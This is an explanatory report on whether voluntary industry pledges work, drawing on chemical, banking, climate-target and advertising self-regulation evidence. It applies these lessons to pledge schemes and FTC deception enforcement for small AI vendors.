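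King and Lenox compared members with other chemical firms, using a public register in which American factories above a certain size must report their toxic emissions. They covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

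Firms were more likely to be members in 1990 if they were larger, concentrated on chemicals, had well-known names, polluted more than similar firms, or operated in the dirtier parts of the industry. To measure fame, King and Lenox asked business students which companies they recognised. Fewer than 4% of the students recognised the average firm in the sample.

Responsible Care therefore appealed both to firms with a well-known name to protect and to firms that could benefit from a shield against criticism. A small AI vendor has no well-known name to protect, so if it joins a similar scheme, it most likely wants to win sales and deflect criticism, though some founders will join because they agree with the rules.

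### What happened to members' pollution

After 1990, members improved more slowly than other firms of similar size, visibility and starting pollution. King and Lenox then ran a stricter test that compared each firm with itself over time, to control for lasting differences between firms that the data don't capture. Members still appeared to improve more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This test had little relevant data, because only firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996 could reveal an effect, and membership grew only from 130 to 160.

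The industry as a whole did cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years. But King and Lenox's estimates imply that, once the programme began, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. One explanation they offer is that campaigners and regulators turned their attention to the firms that hadn't joined. If so, the programme partly served to protect its members, who could point to it when accused of negligence.

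Economists later followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and reached a harsher conclusion. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing three to four years of progress.

That estimate is meant to correct for dirtier firms being keener to join. It predicts each firm's membership from facts that should not themselves affect how much a particular plant pollutes, such as whether the firm already belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. Those firms had to join the programme to stay in the association, so their participation is weaker evidence of their plans. The method fails if long-standing association members would have fallen behind for some other reason.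 Both sets of results still support the cautious conclusion that an unpoliced pledge did not make these plants cleaner.

### The evidence on accidents

Responsible Care may have done better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 chemical plants over the same years, 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a cut of 69.3%. When they compared members with non-members that had similar recorded characteristics, the estimate fell to 0.66. Even the smaller reduction would save $180 million a year.

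The gap between 2.99 and 0.66 shows how much the estimate depends on the method. The larger estimate uses the pressure that pollution regulators put on a firm to predict whether it would join, and assumes that this pressure affected accidents only through membership. That assumption could be wrong, for example if a plant that expects pollution inspectors also maintains its valves better. But members had fewer accidents under both methods, so the result deserves some weight.

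A firm's own interests may explain why accidents fell and pollution did not. An explosion destroys the firm's equipment and stops production, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. The firm therefore has reason to follow advice on preventing explosions even if nobody checks. In the inequality, c is small or negative for safety and larger for pollution.

Small AI vendors probably face a similar split. A vendor gains from following a scheme's advice on preventing crashes and hacking, because outages drive customers away. It gains much less from testing whether its hiring tool rejects older applicants, since those applicants aren't its customers. The head of a pledge scheme could expect good results from sharing technical advice on crashes and hacking, but would need checks and penalties to get vendors to test for bias.

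### What outside certification added

After the criticism, the industry resisted at first, then brought in outside verification and a system for disciplining firms that fell short, King said in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. From 2005, outside auditors had to certify members at both their headquarters and a sample of their plants. Members also had to report their performance to the trade association, which posted the figures on its website, according to Quality Digest.

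King thought early evidence on the reforms was encouraging, but later studies that followed plants before and after the change are less so. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had, on average, no statistically discernible effect on members' emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) looked at 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

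A result like this makes it unlikely that certification led to a large improvement, though a small one can be hard to distinguish from year-to-year changes in emissions. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the chemical firms' certificates confirmed that a firm had a proper management system, not that it had reached a particular level of performance.

The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still publishes good news about its members. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2025* (2025) reports that outsiders audit nearly 1,200 facilities and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. The figures cover members only, and if other chemical firms made the same cut, the programme may have contributed nothing. When an AI scheme announces that its signatories' bias scores have improved, a buyer should likewise ask whether other vendors'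 scores improved as much.

King and Lenox mention one industry programme with a much better reputation. American nuclear power companies set up their own safety institute after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and the political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful at reducing risk. The institute had fewer members than Responsible Care, and they competed less. It could also report a bad plant to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The chemical association held thousands of meetings a year at which executives could embarrass a laggard, but laggards faced little other penalty.

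### Banks that promised net zero

Banks made a more precise promise than the chemical firms did. In 2021 a group formed the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members pledged to cut the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050. Each member had 18 months to set 2030 targets for the most polluting sectors it lent to, and had to report its progress. More than 138 banks, with over 40% of the world's banking assets, had joined by early 2024.

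Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, checked this promise against the European Central Bank's confidential records of individual loans. Of the 331 banking groups in those records, 34 had joined the alliance. Those 34 were much larger, with average assets of €446 billion, compared with about €30 billion for the others. Even before joining, they lent a larger share to mining, which here includes coal, oil and gas. It made up 1.39% of their worldwide lending in 2018, compared with 0.47% for banks that stayed out.

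A fall in a member's lending to oil companies wouldn't show that the pledge worked, because oil companies might have wanted fewer loans. Sastry and colleagues therefore made three comparisons at once: lending before and after a bank joined, in sectors it had targeted and sectors it had not, and at banks that joined and banks that didn't. Suppose a member cuts its oil lending by 5% while its other lending grows by 3%, and a non-member does the same. The member has moved away from oil, but the pledge can't be the reason.

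They found no sign that members moved away from their target sectors faster than other banks. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a relative cut of more than 2.6%. Members didn't charge polluters higher interest or increase their financing of renewable power faster than other banks. Members also didn't appear to persuade their customers to change. Firms that borrowed from them were no more likely to set climate targets of their own, and those firms' officially verified emissions didn't fall significantly.

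Members still benefited from joining. Their overall ratings from MSCI, which grades firms on their environmental and social record, rose by more than half a notch (one notch is the step from AA to AAA). The environmental part of the score rose by 0.77 on a ten-point scale.

The economist Omar Rachedi discussed a later draft of the paper, which had the same main conclusions, at a Banco de España conference. *Business as Usual*, his comments on the draft (Rachedi, 2025), raised several objections. Members were about ten times the size of other banks, and events since 2018, especially in 2020, may have affected large and small banks differently. The share of lending that went to mining also fell in both groups. Perhaps every bank was getting greener, in which case it would be unfair to call the members' pledge a sham. But that would reflect better on the banks than on the pledge, since banks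 that never signed would have kept pace.

Rachedi also asked why some banks hadn't joined the alliance if a bank can improve its rating without changing its lending. One possible answer is that many smaller banks have no such rating to improve. Another is that joining had other drawbacks, including political attacks in the United States. A contributor to Trellis, a trade publication on sustainable business, noted that the alliance closed in October 2025, so nobody will collect its members' reports on their 2030 targets.

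### Why signers look better in some studies

*Walking the Talk?* (2025), however, finds that banks that signed international climate initiatives had greener management and lending practices than banks that didn't. It draws on structured surveys of 644 bank chief executives and heads of credit in 33 low- and middle-income countries. Among 4,719 surveyed firms, those that borrowed from signers were more likely to make green investments.

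Both findings can be true. Suppose the banks that will later sign start with a score of 60 out of 100 for green practices, the rest start at 50, and every bank improves by 5 points over the next few years. A survey at the end would find the signers 10 points ahead, and a study of changes over time would find that signing made no difference. *Walking the Talk?* compared signers with other banks, while Sastry and colleagues measured change.

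Selection must have differed between the two places, though, because the European signers started out with more lending to mining and less to sectors that the EU classes as sustainable. Perhaps Europe's largest banks signed because campaigners were already criticising them, while in poorer countries the signers were banks whose managers cared about the subject. Signing may also have had a real effect in countries where banks started with less expertise and an international initiative could supply it. The evidence differs too, since the bank surveys recorded managers' answers, while the European records show where the money went.

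Firms may also improve just before they sign. *Corporate net zero targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) studied nearly 2,000 large companies, of which 70 had a long-term net zero target in 2019 and 1,236 had one in 2024. Compared with similar companies that had not adopted a target, those that did showed no large or immediate fall in emissions afterwards. The estimates mostly pointed towards a gradual fall, but were too imprecise to confirm it. Companies with stronger climate management were more likely to adopt a target. Some of the more demanding climate management practices improved after adoption, but the improvement often started shortly before it.

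There are two possible explanations for that early improvement. The company may have been changing anyway and announced a target because it was confident of meeting it. Or it may have started the work because it had decided to make a pledge, then announced the pledge once the work was under way. A buyer can sometimes tell which is true of an AI vendor by asking for dates. If the vendor began its bias tests six months before it signed a fairness pledge, it was probably serious, whatever the pledge added. If it has signed but still hasn't begun testing, the signature is poor evidence that it will.

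### What happened to targets that fell due in 2020

Long-term pledges are hard to judge because most deadlines are still decades away, but many companies had set emissions targets for 2020. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) tracks the outcomes of these targets at 1,041 firms, which together produced about 5% of the world's emissions. The data come from annual questionnaires that companies fill in for CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data.

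| Outcome by 2021 | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported meeting the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Reported missing it | 88 | 8.5% |
| Stopped reporting on it | 320 | 30.7% |

The 320 firms in the last row kept answering CDP's questionnaire but no longer mentioned the target. Some had replaced it with a more ambitious one for a later year. Others probably saw that they would miss it. The pandemic explains little, since only 15% of these firms dropped their target in 2020. For targets on total emissions, Jiang and colleagues could work out the result from the firms' other disclosures, and 63.2% of those firms would have missed their target. If the same share applied to all 320, there would be about 200 unreported failures on top of the 88 reported ones, for a true failure rate of about 28%.

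Firms publicised success more readily than failure. Twelve issued press releases about the outcome of their targets, and all twelve had met them. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that failed to meet their targets. Only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure, and only 16 did so in plain words such as "missed".

The media covered only three of the 88 failures and none of the 320 disappearances. In all three cases, the firm had already admitted the failure in its own report. A large company that missed its target therefore had about a 3% chance of press coverage, or close to 1% counting the estimated 200 hidden failures.

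### The penalty for missing and the reward for promising

Jiang and colleagues next looked for signs that anyone had punished the firms that failed. They found that share prices did not move significantly more than the market would predict in the three days around the news, using the dates of the CDP data, the firms' own reports and any press coverage. They also compared firms that failed with firms that succeeded, before and after the outcome. Failure had no significant effect on the tone of media coverage of a firm's environmental record, its environmental ratings from two agencies, or the number of environmental proposals from its shareholders.

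With only 88 failures to study, Jiang and colleagues could have missed a modest penalty. But they also checked whether investors had reacted earlier, when firms first fell behind, and whether people were forgiving because of the pandemic or because the targets were very ambitious. None of these explained the result. The one exception was that MSCI gave lower environmental scores to firms that had missed easy targets.

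Announcing a target did improve the tone of a company's media coverage and its scores from both rating agencies, although its share price again didn't react. A company could therefore benefit as soon as it made a promise and expect few consequences if it later broke it. Firms that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records, which would make sense if they had noticed how little happened to firms that broke their promises.

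Two of the three failures that reached the press suggest that publicity can hurt a firm. Headlines reported that Kraft Heinz and FedEx had missed their targets. From the day before the story to ten days after it, Kraft Heinz's shares fell 5.8% and FedEx's 4.2% relative to what the market's movement would predict. Shareholders of both firms filed environmental proposals the following year. Other news could have moved the two share prices, so these cases don't establish how large the penalty is. But even if every published failure cost a firm 5% of its value, a 3% chance of publication would make the expected loss less than 0.2%.

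Those firms also suffered for being honest, because the press learned of the failures only after the firms admitted them. A pledge scheme can remove the advantage of silence by keeping its own list of promises and due dates. When a date passes, the scheme would mark the promise "met", "missed" or "no answer" beside the firm's name. CDP's records let researchers find the 320 disappearances, but only by comparing several years of questionnaires, and small AI vendors' pledges lack even records like these.

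### What an unknown AI vendor stands to lose

No study has followed small AI vendors in this way, so what follows is inference. The companies in the 2020 study were large, and investors and rating agencies were watching many of them. If the press missed 85 of their 88 admitted failures, it will almost certainly miss a fifteen-person vendor that stops testing its software. Regulators might notice, but legal penalties depend on who complains and what the vendor can pay.

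A small vendor usually has no traded shares and no environmental or ethical rating, so it can't face the penalties that the climate studies looked for and did not find. It can lose customers if it breaks a pledge, but customers also reward it for making one. A buyer may ask in a questionnaire whether the vendor has a responsible AI policy and never ask about it again after the sale.

Suppose a vendor has 20 customers and expects to earn $30,000 of future profit from each. It can save $30,000 by skipping the bias tests it pledged to run this year. Each customer has a 1% chance of finding out, and will leave if it does, but won't tell the others. The vendor's expected loss is 20 times 1% of $30,000, or $6,000, so a vendor motivated only by money will skip the tests. Each customer's chance of finding out would have to reach 5% for the expected loss to equal the savings.

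Even when a breach becomes public, an unknown vendor may not bear the full blame. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm could harm others in the industry, and that this spillover grew after a major crisis and shrank after Responsible Care began. People who have never heard of a vendor may likewise conclude that AI hiring tools in general are unfair, in which case the vendor's careful competitors would share the damage.

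This gives careful vendors a good reason to set up a pledge scheme. A scheme might also calm buyers after a scandal, as Responsible Care seems to have done for chemical firms. But unless the scheme also finds and names the members that break its rules, calming buyers could leave careless members with less to lose than before.

### When the buyers know one another

News of a broken pledge may spread much faster in a narrow market. Some small AI vendors sell only to a narrow group, such as the children's hospitals of one country or school districts in one state whose technology directors meet every few months. Everyone who might buy from such a vendor may know it well, even if the public doesn't.

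Suppose that any of the same vendor's 20 customers who discovers the breach tells all the others. If each has a separate 1% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. All 20 would then leave, so the expected loss is 18% of $600,000, or about $109,000. That is more than three times what the vendor saves by skipping the tests, even though each customer is no more likely to notice the breach than before. Losing prospective customers who hear the story would add to the loss.

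Obscurity doesn't protect a vendor in such a market, so a buyer can reasonably give its pledge more weight. The vendor probably knows that its customers talk to each other, and may take more care from the start. A buyer can test whether the market works this way by asking two or three of the vendor's other customers when they last heard something bad about a supplier and what they did about it. The buyer should also speak to at least one customer that has left, since the vendor will choose its references from those that stayed.

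Several things can weaken the effect. The 18% figure assumes that each customer has an independent chance of noticing the breach. If the breach is invisible from outside, as with a chatbot that sends data to servers abroad, all 20 will miss it and have nothing to tell each other. Customers may also stay after bad news because moving their records to a new system is expensive. If only a quarter of them left, the expected loss would fall to about $27,000, and skipping the tests would again be profitable. The manager who chose the tool may also prefer not to tell colleagues at other hospitals that it was a mistake.

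Customers also have to care about the promise the vendor broke. A hospital will probably warn others about a tool that loses appointments, because lost appointments hurt the hospital. An employer whose screening tool rejects too many older applicants may notice nothing wrong with the people it hires, and the rejected applicants who could have complained don't attend employers' meetings.

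## Ask who can complain: the evidence from advertising self-regulation

A competitor that loses sales because a company broke a promise has more reason to complain than a customer who loses nothing. Advertising self-regulation in the United States has relied on competitors' complaints for decades. In 1971, as government scrutiny of advertising grew, the industry created the National Advertising Division (NAD) to judge whether national advertisements were truthful. NAD, now part of the non-profit BBB National Programs, can't fine a company or order it to withdraw an advertisement, yet few of its cases end with an advertiser refusing to cooperate.

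### A case from complaint to referral

Suppose Acme, the imaginary hiring-tool vendor, advertises "bias-free screening", and a competitor called Birch thinks the claim is false. Under the rules in BBB National Programs' *The Advertising Industry's Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025), any person or company may complain about an advertisement, whether it is aimed at businesses or consumers. Birch has to identify itself to Acme and pay a fee. For a company that isn't a partner of the organisation, the standard fee starts at $10,500 and rises with revenue to $50,400, according to BBB National Programs' published fee table. NAD can also open a case itself.

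Acme pays nothing to respond and has 15 business days to send NAD its evidence. BBB National Programs' *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the burden of proof is on the advertiser, so Acme must show that its evidence supports the words "bias-free", and Birch doesn't have to prove that the tool is biased. Acme may withhold trade secrets from Birch if it shows them to NAD and gives Birch a summary.

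Birch then has 10 business days to reply, and Acme has another 10 to answer. NAD usually meets each side separately and issues its decision within 20 business days of the last meeting. The whole process takes four to six months. A dispute about a single simple issue can go through a faster track in 20 business days, though the minimum fee is higher.

If NAD finds the claim unsupported, it recommends that Acme change or drop it. Acme has five business days to say whether it will comply or appeal. An appeal costs up to $33,750 on the standard track. Five members of the National Advertising Review Board hear it: three from advertisers, one from an advertising agency and one from outside the industry. They review the same evidence afresh.

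NAD announces every decision in a press release, and neither side may use the decision for publicity. NAD can later ask Acme what it has changed, either on its own initiative or because Birch has complained again. If Acme ignores the original complaint, rejects the recommendation, or agrees to it and then does nothing, NAD can refer the case to a government agency, usually the FTC, and tell the press.

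### The record on compliance and referral

NAD closed 143 cases in 2025. The table groups the results given in BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Advertiser had support for all the claims | 6 |
| Advertiser changed or dropped claims | 58 |
| Some claims supported, others changed or dropped | 28 |
| Closed for administrative reasons | 19 |
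| Check on an earlier decision, closed without referral | 20 |
| Check on an earlier decision, referred to government | 4 |
| Other cases referred to government | 8 |

Only 12 cases, or 8%, ended in referral. The review board upheld NAD in all eight appeals it heard. But the 8% doesn't measure how often advertisers broke their promises, because NAD does not formally check every advertiser that agrees to comply. When it did check, it referred four of 24 cases. The checked cases were probably worse than average, since a check can start with a complaint that the advertiser hasn't changed anything.

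In an article republished by BBB National Programs, NAD staff attorney Alexander Goldman counted the outcomes of cases that NAD had referred to the FTC. The FTC closed 38 of these cases from 2015 to 2018. The advertiser changed or dropped its advertising in 14 and went back to NAD in 13. The FTC closed three after reviewing evidence that NAD had not seen, and took no action in eight. Referral therefore led to a change or a return to NAD in 71% of the cases, though Goldman left out cases that were still open or outside the FTC's jurisdiction.

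Companies often cooperate once the FTC contacts them. Aubio Life Sciences, which sells a cold sore gel, rejected NAD's recommendation after a challenge by GlaxoSmithKline but changed its advertising after the FTC contacted it, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *NAD to FTC What Next*. Mondaq's *What Happens When NAD Refers a Matter to the FTC* reports that The Coldest Water, which had not taken part in its NAD case, agreed to do so after the FTC told it about the referral. A company that holds out can delay the outcome for years. NAD referred the supplement seller Coorga Nutraceuticals in December 2013, and almost three years later the FTC won its case and a payment of $391,335.

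Nearly all these figures and accounts come from NAD or from lawyers who work on such cases. The FTC posts its closing letters online, so outsiders can check what happened to referred cases, but not whether advertisers kept the promises they made to NAD.

The most thorough assessment, the American Bar Association's *Self-Regulation of Advertising in the United States* (2015), has the same weakness. It concluded that the system worked well, but the president of the council that oversaw NAD had requested the project, and the 59-person working group described its own members as "stakeholders, supporters, and users". They came mainly from large advertisers, trade associations and law firms that argue NAD cases, and none represented a consumer group.

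Their criticisms are more persuasive than their praise because they had less reason to exaggerate the criticisms. They wanted faster decisions and couldn't find out how NAD spent its money. A minority wanted NAD to stop opening its own cases and concentrate on disputes between competitors. That would suit companies that pay to bring disputes, but it would leave nobody to challenge a false claim that harms only the public.

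### Why advertisers cooperate

Competitors brought 106 of the 143 cases that the National Advertising Division (NAD) closed in 2025. NAD opened 34 itself, public interest groups brought three, and consumers brought none. A phone company that loses customers to a rival's false offer has money at stake, lawyers to write the complaint, and staff who already study the rival's advertisements.

The claims are also public, so a competitor can find them without inside information. Because the advertiser has to produce the evidence, suspicion can be enough to start a case. In the inequality, both features raise p, the chance of discovery and proof, and the threat of referral raises S, the penalty. In its early years, Responsible Care had neither a complainant with money at stake nor an enforcer.

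NAD's founders at first kept its cases secret unless an advertiser defied the review board. In 1972 a writer for *Advertising Age* complained that this secrecy "shields incompetence and non-performance". The board soon agreed to publish its decisions and name the parties, which helped win over sceptics at the FTC.

Cooperation is also easy, because NAD asks a company to change only its advertisement. If Acme can't support "bias-free screening", it can delete the phrase from its website in a minute and keep selling the same tool, so c is small in the inequality. High compliance with such requests is therefore weak evidence for a buyer that a vendor would rebuild a biased product if a self-regulatory body asked it to.

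### Codes that competitors have little reason to enforce

If competitors' self-interest explains much of NAD's success, codes should work less well where no competitor gains by complaining, as with food advertising to children. A cereal maker may gain from proving a rival's health claim false, but it gains little from a campaign against advertising sugary cereal to children if it sells sugary cereal too.

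The Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative, also run by BBB National Programs, asks its members either not to advertise to children or to advertise only products that meet its nutrition criteria. *Evaluating Industry Self-Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (Kunkel, Castonguay and Filer, 2015) compared 625 food advertisements from children's television in 2007, soon after the scheme began, with 354 from 2013. In 2013, 80.5% of the advertisements were for products in the poorest of three nutritional categories, which was not a significant improvement on 2007.

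Kunkel and colleagues attributed this to weak nutrition standards and to the many advertisers that had not joined, so the result is not evidence that members broke their pledges. Supporters of the scheme say members nearly always keep them. They can also point out that each company used its own nutrition criteria until the end of 2013, and that common criteria have applied since. But a member can fully keep a weak pledge, and its competitors had no commercial reason to demand a stricter one.

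The evidence on beer comes closer to testing whether companies obey their own code. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the US Beer Institute's Self-Regulation Code Governing the Content of Beer Advertising*, Babor, Xuan and colleagues (2013) asked 15 public health professionals to rate all 289 beer advertisements broadcast nationally during college basketball tournaments from 1999 to 2008. Between 35% and 74% of the advertisements broke the code, depending on the version of the code and the scoring method. Common faults were linking beer with social success and using content that appealed to people under 21, and a brewer whose own advertisements do the same has little to gain by reporting another.

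Defenders of the code can object that public health professionals may be stricter than ordinary viewers, and the wide range does suggest that much depends on judgement. The industry did better on a numerical rule, which required adults of legal drinking age to make up at least about 70% of an advertisement's expected audience. The FTC's *Self-Regulation in the Alcohol Industry* (2014) found that about 93% of placements met this standard. The FTC had ordered 14 large companies to hand over their data, so an enforcer was also reviewing the results. Competitors had little reason to police either rule, so a lack of complaints from them can't fully explain the beer results.

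From the early 1950s, American television stations that signed the broadcasters' code accepted limits on advertising time. A station that broke them risked losing little more than the right to display a seal. Competing stations had little reason to report violations, since few viewers would have changed channel over a missing seal. In 1979 the Justice Department sued the National Association of Broadcasters, arguing that the limits kept advertising time scarce and expensive. A federal judge struck down one of the code's rules in 1982, and the association then abandoned the code. Its defenders could fairly say that it had protected children from some advertising, and in 1990 Congress set legal limits on advertising during children's programmes. An AI scheme can reduce the antitrust risk by setting rules on honesty and testing but not on prices or output.

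### Two decisions on AI that detects falls

NAD has started to examine AI claims, mostly on its own initiative. One recent case concerned SafelyYou, which sells care homes a camera system that detects residents' falls. According to Kilpatrick Townsend's *AI Claims Under the Microscope*, the company submitted data on more than 143,000 falls at nearly 500 homes, along with published studies and surveys.

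BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain SafelyYou Safety AI Claims Supported* (2026) reports that in August of that year NAD accepted SafelyYou's claim that its system alerts staff within seconds. NAD also accepted the claim of "over 99% accuracy", provided SafelyYou disclosed that the figure came from a single study. It recommended that SafelyYou drop "industry-leading capabilities and reliability", because the company had no reliable comparison with competitors. SafelyYou said it would comply with all the recommendations.

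NAD also objected to the broad claim "Proven to reduce falls, risk, and costs while elevating care". SafelyYou had said in its own report that its data couldn't establish cause. Yet NAD accepted a narrower claim that the system was "proven to reduce falls by 40%" in the homes SafelyYou serves. Limiting a claim to existing customers makes it more precise but doesn't show whether the system caused the improvement. A care home should still ask what else those customers changed at the same time.

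Kami Vision, which sells a similar system, ended its inquiry sooner by permanently dropping the claims at issue in May 2026, including one that its AI detected falls with very high accuracy, according to BBB National Programs' *In National Advertising Division Inquiry, Kami Vision Voluntarily Discontinues Claims* (2026). NAD will treat the change as if NAD had recommended it. But it never ruled on whether the claims were true, so homes that had already bought the cameras learned nothing about how well they worked.

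NAD opened both cases itself, although the two companies sell similar products and either could have challenged the other. It can't open many. Kami Vision was its fourth AI-related inquiry in 12 months, according to Mon (2026) in *NAD Continues To Scrutinize AI Claims*. Few decisions examine the technology in depth. Katten's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny of AI Advertising Claims* found only one decision in 2025 that directly examined both the technical support for an "AI-powered" claim and the message of particular advertisements.

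### Would a competitor notice a broken safety promise?

A competitor can read "bias-free screening" on a vendor's home page and challenge it. NAD's definition of advertising includes claims on a company's website, so it could cover a principles page meant to win customers. But if a vendor promises to delete call recordings after 30 days and keeps them for years, competitors can't see that it still has them. AllHere's competitors could not have known from its advertisements where its chatbot sent pupils' data.

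NAD's rule on the burden of proof helps a little, because a competitor could still demand evidence that the vendor deletes recordings. But the competitor would be paying to bring a case based on a guess. NAD may also refuse a case that is too technical for it to analyse, and it deals only with advertising that reaches a large part of the country. A vendor's promise in one clinic's questionnaire would probably fall outside NAD's rules, however much the clinic relied on it.

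A self-regulatory body can review a company's practices as well as its advertising if its rules allow. NAD and its sister unit for children's advertising jointly reviewed the claims and privacy practices of a company that sold a "smart" baby monitor. Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard Monthly Update January 2026* (2026) reports that the two bodies recommended changes to the advertising but found no breach of the children's unit's privacy guidelines. An AI scheme would need the power to review practices in every case.

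### Can small vendors afford to complain?

NAD introduced a lower fee in 2020 to "encourage participation from small businesses", according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *NAD Announces Updated Filing Fees*. But the lowest band covers any company with revenue below $250 million, so a fifteen-person start-up pays the same as a firm a hundred times its size. The start-up can ask for a waiver if it proves hardship, but it may also want to hire a lawyer.

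Small competitors also have a reason to wait for someone else to complain. Suppose Acme's false claim costs ten competitors $10,000 of profit each. Together they lose $100,000, so a complaint costing $10,500 would be worthwhile for the group. But no single competitor would recover its fee, and each would prefer that another paid. A trade association could solve this by filing on behalf of all ten, which NAD's rules allow.

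A company may also avoid challenging a competitor's claims because its own are no better. ZenBusiness and Tailor Brands, which both help people set up companies, challenged each other in 2025, and both changed or dropped some of their claims. If every vendor of hiring tools advertises fairness without good evidence, a vendor that complains about another can expect a complaint in return.

### Do unknown companies answer?

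Little-known companies seem less likely to cooperate than large ones. In Goldman's figures for 2017 and 2018, two-thirds of referrals involved an advertiser that had never taken part in an NAD case. Laura Brett, then NAD's director, said many companies that failed to take part had never heard of NAD, and many of those it was trying to reach were small businesses (Shaheen and Renick, 2018, *Demystifying the NAD Referral Process*). Some may have mistaken NAD's letter for junk mail.

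In 2025 the owner of the air purifier brand Levoit challenged four obscure Chinese sellers of replacement filters. NAD referred two to the government and closed the other two cases for administrative reasons. The same year it referred the skincare company Primally Pure to the Federal Trade Commission for failing to respond (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Refers Primally Pure to the Federal Trade Commission*, 2025).

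These cases don't show how often first-time advertisers respond, because those that did respond don't appear among the referrals. Still, a large advertiser expects to deal with NAD again and may want its help against a competitor, while a small AI vendor may expect neither. The threat of FTC action also depends on whether the vendor believes a busy agency will pursue a company of its size.

### What an AI pledge scheme would need

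A scheme for small AI vendors could copy much of NAD's procedure, but it would have to replace the competitor who reads the advertisements with people who can see how the product behaves. It would need:

1. **Free complaints from people close to the product.** Customers, staff, pupils' families and rejected job applicants should all be able to complain. The scheme should protect staff from being identified to their employer, which NAD's rules on naming the complainant would not do. Someone in Whiteley's position at AllHere would then have had somewhere to go besides a district that didn't answer.
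2. **A duty on the vendor to produce evidence.** Signatories could agree to answer within 15 business days with dated test results or logs. The scheme could keep trade secrets from competitors, as NAD does.
3. **Access to the product.** The scheme's staff would need a test account and enough technical skill to use it, because a vendor's documents may be wrong.
4. **Money for its own checks.** Membership fees could pay for random tests of promises that no outsider can observe. They could also pay for complaints about false claims that harm many small competitors a little.
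5. **A remedy beyond deleting the promise.** A vendor that has broken its pledge should have to fix the product or tell existing customers that it won't. Otherwise it can follow Kami Vision's example and withdraw the words.
6. **Publication of every result, including silence.** For an unknown vendor a press release may have no readers, so the scheme should also write directly to the vendor's customers. That requires each signatory to give the scheme an up-to-date customer list in confidence.
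7. **An enforcer that has agreed to read referrals.** The FTC or a state attorney general could promise at least to contact each vendor that refuses to answer or comply. The scheme should publish what happened next, so that vendors and buyers can judge whether the threat is real.

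## Ask what the law adds: deception cases and vendors that cannot pay

No law requires a vendor to publish a pledge, but a false pledge can violate Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices in the United States. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) defines deception as a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. "Material" means likely to affect the customer's decision, such as whether to buy.

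This test covers voluntary statements as well as required ones. The statement only has to be likely to mislead, so the FTC doesn't need to find a customer who was fooled or prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A promise about future conduct usually counts too, because it tells customers how the company operates. If a vendor's website says "we delete recordings after 30 days" and the vendor keeps them for years, the sentence misleads customers for as long as it stays up. The FTC used this law against TRUSTe and Illuminate.

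Vague praise, such as "the smartest choice for schools", usually doesn't count as deception because a reasonable customer wouldn't take it as a statement of fact. Lawyers call it puffery. Workado, an Arizona company, advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as both "one of the most trusted" and 98.3% accurate. The FTC quoted both claims in its complaint but charged the company only over the accuracy figure.

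### Workado's 98% claim

Workado said it had trained the tool on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC, Workado had not trained it and had used a free model that students in Norway built for an undergraduate thesis. The students had trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

The 98.3% came from the students' own tests on academic writing. Workado's customers mostly submitted other kinds of text, on which the model's best overall accuracy was 74.5% and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. The students had posted these results online, but Workado advertised the 98.3% without testing the tool on the kinds of text its customers submitted.

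The FTC told the press that the product was 53% accurate on general text and "did no better than a coin toss". That is a little unfair to Workado, because 53% is the share of AI-written text that the model caught. Its overall accuracy was 74.5%, which is better than guessing but still far below 98.3%.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, required no payment and let the company keep selling the detector. Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. It must keep its test data and any documents explaining why that data suits the product's expected uses. It also had to email its subscribers about the settlement and must send the FTC sworn compliance reports for four years. The order lasts 20 years, and each violation could cost up to $53,088.

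Two advocacy groups also asked the FTC to require independent testing of the detector. The FTC declined, saying that the duty to hold evidence was enough. An earlier FTC summary, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), described a duty to post an account of that evidence online within a day of making a claim, but the final order doesn't include it. So customers who want to see the evidence still have to ask for it.

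Many small AI vendors could make Workado's mistake, because they also rent or borrow a model and have its developer's test results available. A figure that is accurate for the model can be wrong for the vendor's product. A buyer should ask what material the test used and how similar it is to the buyer's own. The law gives only limited guidance on what counts as a good answer. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing.

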